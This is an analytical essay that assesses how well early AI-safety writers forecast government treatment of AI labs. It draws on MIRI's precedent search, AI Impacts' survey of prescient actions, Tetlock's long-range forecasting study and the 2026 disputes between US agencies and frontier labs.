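The early forecasts contain almost no analysis of laws and institutions. Someone who asked in 2013 what an American president can legally do to a company would soon have come across the steel seizure case, export licensing and the encryption disputes of the 1990s. All three bear on what happened in 2026. Proponents of the soft nationalization thesis used this kind of analysis in 2024. They listed possible measures and matched many of them with precedents, including the inspectors the nuclear regulator stations at power plants, the War Industries Board of the First World War, and the government's control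 over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. The thesis fits events well so far, but it came too late to prove that the same method would have worked in 2013.

### MIRI's search for precedents

MIRI's project is the most deliberate early attempt to learn from past officials. MIRI wanted to know how well policy-makers would handle the invention of AGI, and what that implied about how much effort to spend on AI risk compared with other problems. It asked Jonah Sinick to investigate and committed in advance to publishing their whole email exchange with minor editing, which made it harder to leave out cases with unwelcome results.

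They began by listing six features that a useful precedent should share with AGI:

- The threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time.
- The world has very little experience with it.
- A good outcome may require difficult global coordination.
- Preparing well may take a lot of careful work in advance.
- Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
- Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

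Most of the cases turned out to be poor matches.

| Case | What Sinick found | Value as a precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | The harm falls mostly on poor people in poor countries, so policy-makers have less personal reason to act | Limited |
| 2008 financial crisis | It hurt many powerful people, who still failed to recognize the problem and coordinate | A small reason for concern |
| Geomagnetic storms | Even the highest estimate of expected losses was far below the cost of the financial crisis | Too small to compare |
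| Smallpox eradication | The disease was thousands of years old, and several countries had already eliminated it | Only somewhat similar |
| Cuban missile crisis | Leaders made many poor decisions although their own lives were at risk | Needs more study |
| Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Governments may have solved a global problem surprisingly quickly | Needs more study |
| Cyberwarfare | Experts disagreed about what the risks were and how large | Needs more study |

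The comparison of storms with the 2008 financial crisis shows how rough the method was. Estimates of expected storm losses ranged from $30 million to $30 billion a year. The top figure adds up to $1.5 trillion over fifty years. The crisis, which Sinick treated as roughly a once-in-fifty-years event, cost Americans about $13 trillion.

Sinick based his impressions of the financial crisis on one book, *After the Music Stopped*, by Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. He noticed that senior officials had been overconfident and had dismissed warnings about unlikely disasters, and that some dangers went unaddressed because no agency was responsible for them. He thought officials might neglect AI for the same reasons, particularly if they considered the risk small and assumed somebody else would deal with it. Sinick called this a "small but significant challenge" to the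 view that officials would succeed.

MIRI described its findings as preliminary and drew no confident conclusion. It listed subjects for later work, including the Iraq War, nuclear proliferation, genetic engineering and pandemics. In a related post, *Elites and AI*, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, asked whether the world's elites would navigate the creation of AI "just fine" and answered "probably not". People around MIRI were also discussing a more hopeful argument that if visible signs precede AI, elites will probably take safety measures, and those measures will probably be enough. Signs came before any intelligence explosion, and governments responded with model testing, incident channels and a task force. It is still unknown whether that is enough, and Muehlhauser's forecast can't be scored because "just fine" is too vague.

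The project's choice of features limited it more than its short research time did. All six describe the danger or people's reasons for dealing with it, and none concerns who owns the technology, which officials have authority over it, or what they can do short of a ban. Even a perfect match on all six would therefore have revealed little about how a government deals with a private lab. The government's takeover of the insurer AIG during the financial crisis was relevant evidence, but MIRI used the crisis only to ask whether officials see disasters coming. Its worry that nobody would be responsible also looks dated. By late 2026 the Commerce Department, the Pentagon, the NSA and a White House task force were all dealing with frontier AI, and the problem was that they sometimes worked against one another.

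### Whether anyone has prepared for a distant threat

*Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), by the small research group AI Impacts, looked for people who had worked on a severe and complex problem decades ahead, without widespread concern among scientists, experience with similar problems or feedback on their progress. If such efforts usually failed, preparing early for AI might fail too.

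Rick Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and rated them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. He weighted the number of years in advance at 20, the lack of feedback at 10, the complexity of the prediction at 5, novelty at 3, and severity, specificity and scientific concern at 2 each. For comparison, he also rated Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to keep the research from Germany.

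None of the new cases beat Szilárd's score of 7.24. Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about resistance to penicillin came closest with 7.11, and the average was 5.6. Korzekwa did not rate one case, a 2006 conference on post-quantum cryptography, because he could not find enough information. The scores are imprecise, since his high estimates were on average 80 percent above his low ones. AI Impacts concluded that it had found no clear example, though six cases deserved a closer look.

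People preparing for distant threats had usually received more feedback than Korzekwa expected. Before Hurricane Katrina, for example, planners could learn from other hurricanes. He suggested that either feedback is common and people working on AI will get it too, or AI is unusual in offering little. For relations between governments and labs, the first explanation seems more likely. Since 2023, officials and companies have had reporting rules, testing agreements, lawsuits and accidents to learn from. Writers in 2010 had none of these, so it is reasonable to expect less of their forecasts than of those written after 2023.

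Open Quantum Safe, one of the six promising cases, develops post-quantum encryption, the kind that the NSA urged everyone to adopt in December 2026. Because cryptographers had prepared for quantum computers, they had a defense partly ready when AI became the more urgent threat. A vague forecast can also be useful if it leads people to build something that works against several dangers.

### Five suspected errors

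A feature of old forecasts counts as an error only if it made forecasts worse. Mistakes are easy to list in hindsight, so each suspected error needs to be compared with forecasts that shared the feature and came out right.

Several writers named an endpoint and skipped the stages before it. Tomasik forecast confiscation but did not mention testing agreements, export letters or contract disputes. Naming stages also lets people check a forecast while its endpoint is still far away. Bostrom put monitoring before nationalization, so people can already judge the monitoring part of his forecast. McGinnis's forecast about treaties named only an outcome and has held up so far, but stages matter less when the forecast is that nothing will happen.

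Forecasts that treated the state as one actor went most wrong where parts of the government disagreed. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the NSA used its model, and a federal judge blocked the broadest penalties. The West Point forecast also treated the US government as one actor, but it has been right because no powerful part of the government wanted to ban advanced AI. This simplification is safe when everyone who could block or force a decision wants the same thing. Jade Leung's 2019 thesis avoided it, but didn't produce a forecast clear enough to include in the table.

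The most damaging error was probably inferring what governments would do from what they wanted. Writers who assumed that a government wanting control of a lab would seize it overlooked cost, legal authority and easier alternatives. The West Point cadets and staff are again the counterexample, since they reasoned from motive alone and were right. But they were predicting restraint, which requires no money or statute. Motives are therefore a better guide to what states will refrain from doing than to what they will do.

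Bostrom thought monitoring would be hard, and McGinnis thought it would be impossible, because both assumed AI would stay cheap. Altman made a related mistake about companies' budgets. Nobody in the table expected chips to become the main thing that governments restrict. Assuming that AI would stay cheap was reasonable in 2010 but not by 2018, when Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled roughly every three and a half months since 2012. McGinnis has so far been right that there would be no treaty, even though frontier AI can no longer be built in a garage.

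In summer 2026 Muehlhauser asked Claude to judge how prescient several early texts were, and published the answers without checking them. His summary in *How prescient was the early AI safety community?* (2026) was that Yudkowsky's 2006 draft and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* both got the shape of the problem mostly right and the shape of the technology mostly wrong. Claude's opinion calls for some caution because its maker is a party to many of these events. But the summary fits the forecasts about governments, several of which were wrong because their authors expected a technology that one person could develop at home.

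None of the eighteen forecasts has a date, and only the race model yields probabilities, which depend on values that nobody has measured. An undated forecast can still come true, as Allen and Chan's did within a few years. Leaving out the date mostly protects forecasts that have not come true, because they have no deadline to miss. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 prediction of a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 is much more useful because readers can check it, though that also makes it riskier for him.

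### What research on long-range forecasting adds

Muehlhauser later worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where he studied how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reported that he could learn little from the old forecasting exercises he found. Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. For instance, a 1964 study predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but didn't specify how accurate they had to be. By contrast, a 1980 forecast of a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000 was easy to check (the true figure was about 6.1 billion).

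Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and the exercises seldom included a simple baseline. Usually nobody planned to check the forecasts, so forecasters had little reason to be careful. Muehlhauser added that even a good record on one kind of question might not carry over to others. The early AI writers therefore had faults that were common among forecasters, and their predictions are about as hard to score as those of the professional futurists of the 1960s, although some of the AI writers belonged to a community that took pride in careful reasoning about probability.

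The best evidence on long-range political forecasts comes from a 2023 paper by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. It scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups forecast whether particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether particular borders would change over the same periods. The scores below are average Brier scores, where 0 is perfect.

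| Subject | Specialists | Others | Share of cases that changed within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 12% |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 23% |

Specialists forecast clearly better than non-specialists on nuclear weapons, but not on borders. Accuracy fell on both subjects as forecasts looked further ahead, about two and a half times as fast on borders. Over 10 and 25 years, the nuclear specialists did much better than a rule of always giving change a probability of zero, which would have scored 0.12 on the 25-year nuclear questions.

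Real foresight means identifying the cases where something will change, as some specialists did with Pakistan and North Korea. The early AI writers haven't met that standard, because the four full successes in the table of AI forecasts predicted continuity. But the study had few participants, who answered quickly on a scale with steps of 0.1, and 65% of all answers were zero.

It is unclear whether relations between governments and labs are more like nuclear programs or border changes. Data centers, like nuclear programs, take years to build and leave physical traces. But policy toward the labs has depended on elections, personal quarrels and a few officials' decisions, as border changes do. A specialist might have foreseen that large computing sites would attract regulation, but not which weekend Fable 5 would go offline.

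Tetlock and colleagues also note that people tend to underestimate how fast a small yearly risk adds up. An event with a 3 percent chance each year has a 26 percent chance of happening within ten years, 53 percent within twenty-five and 95 percent within a century. A writer who thought confiscation very unlikely in any given year could therefore honestly say that it would happen "at some point", but readers would probably imagine a much higher yearly risk.

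### Fast technology and slower politics

Recent forecasts about AI itself have mostly made the opposite error, expecting too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on political questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers had thought extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70 to 90 percent of its pace.

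The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026. He had forecast a 7 percent chance of one by the end of 2027.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for most tests that year were fairly close. Forecasters expected a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, and the result was 40.7 percent. But they missed by 20 percentage points on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Hacking was the ability that brought the US government into decisions about releases the following year, so forecasters who misjudged it could easily misjudge the politics too.

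Todd notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output yet. Technology can therefore advance faster than forecasters expect while institutions change at a more familiar speed. Some early writers who expected drastic government action may have judged the technology well but overestimated how quickly a state turns alarm into law, budgets and control.

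Conditional questions are also harder to forecast than ordinary ones, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Specialized AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse. Many of the early forecasts are conditional, and even the best forecasters of 2026 have not mastered forecasts of that kind.

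### Whether the forecasts changed events

Early AI risk writing could affect the events it predicted, because the founders of AI labs and some officials read it. Tomasik worried about this in 2013. A friend had told him that if the idea of an AI arms race became widely known, governments might start racing sooner and leave less time for safety research. Tomasik considered encouraging international cooperation without explaining why, since people can support it for many other reasons.

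In the end he thought open discussion was not too risky. Powerful AI was already familiar from films, so the basic idea was hard to contain. Governments could not design ways to verify an agreement without knowing what technology it covered. He expected them to be less likely to panic and more likely to cooperate if they thought about the problem decades early. He said he was open to changing his mind.

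At West Point, the cadets and staff arrived at the logic of a race in a single conversation, as any military planner could, which supports his view that silence would have achieved little. A skeptical commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* makes a similar point about superintelligence, noting that *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968 and *The Terminator* in 1984.

The influence on the labs is easier to trace. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Amodei took part in a 2013 conversation about AI risk with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) points out that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings they give now before they had companies. He uses this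 to defend their sincerity, but it also means some of them already had the early arguments in mind when they founded their labs.

In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj compares Amodei with Szilárd, who first tried to keep his discovery quiet but later urged the US government to build a bomb because he feared Germany would build one. It is less obvious, henryaj suggests, that the labs' founders faced such a rival.

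There is less evidence that the forecasts influenced officials. The Anti-Catastrophe League's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025) credits Bostrom's institute with helping to bring discussion of superintelligence to UN headquarters. Jason Matheny, who ran the intelligence agencies' research arm when it commissioned Allen and Chan's study, had worked at the same institute. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that Representative Brad Sherman held up a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in Congress in January 2026. These examples show that officials encountered the ideas, but they don't show that officials acted on them. ChatGPT, Mythos and fear of China are enough to explain most of what the US government did.

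Early AI risk writing may have undermined one of its own forecasts. Tomasik and Altman expected governments to dominate AI development, but the early writing may have helped create OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, private companies that outspent governments. Large private labs would probably have emerged without it, perhaps a few years later and with fewer founders who worried about extinction. Google already had its own AI researchers, who invented the transformer, and Meta and the Chinese labs had ordinary commercial reasons to compete.

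That last difference matters for relations with the state. Anthropic, whose founders cared about the risks of AI, refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A more conventional supplier might have agreed. The early writers may therefore have contributed to a conflict that none of them predicted.

A forecast can also turn out wrong because people heeded it and avoided the danger. That is a weak defense of the confiscation forecast, because access, cost and law explain why the US government left the labs private, and there is no sign that officials were responding to Tomasik or Bostrom.

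Nobody can settle these questions by experiment, because that would require rerunning history from 2010 without the early writers. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute studies cause and effect this way in the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. Tomasik's hope that early discussion would lead to cooperation was also never tested, because governments did not use the time. The first official US–China talks on AI took place in May 2024, more than a year after the US began restricting chip exports to China.
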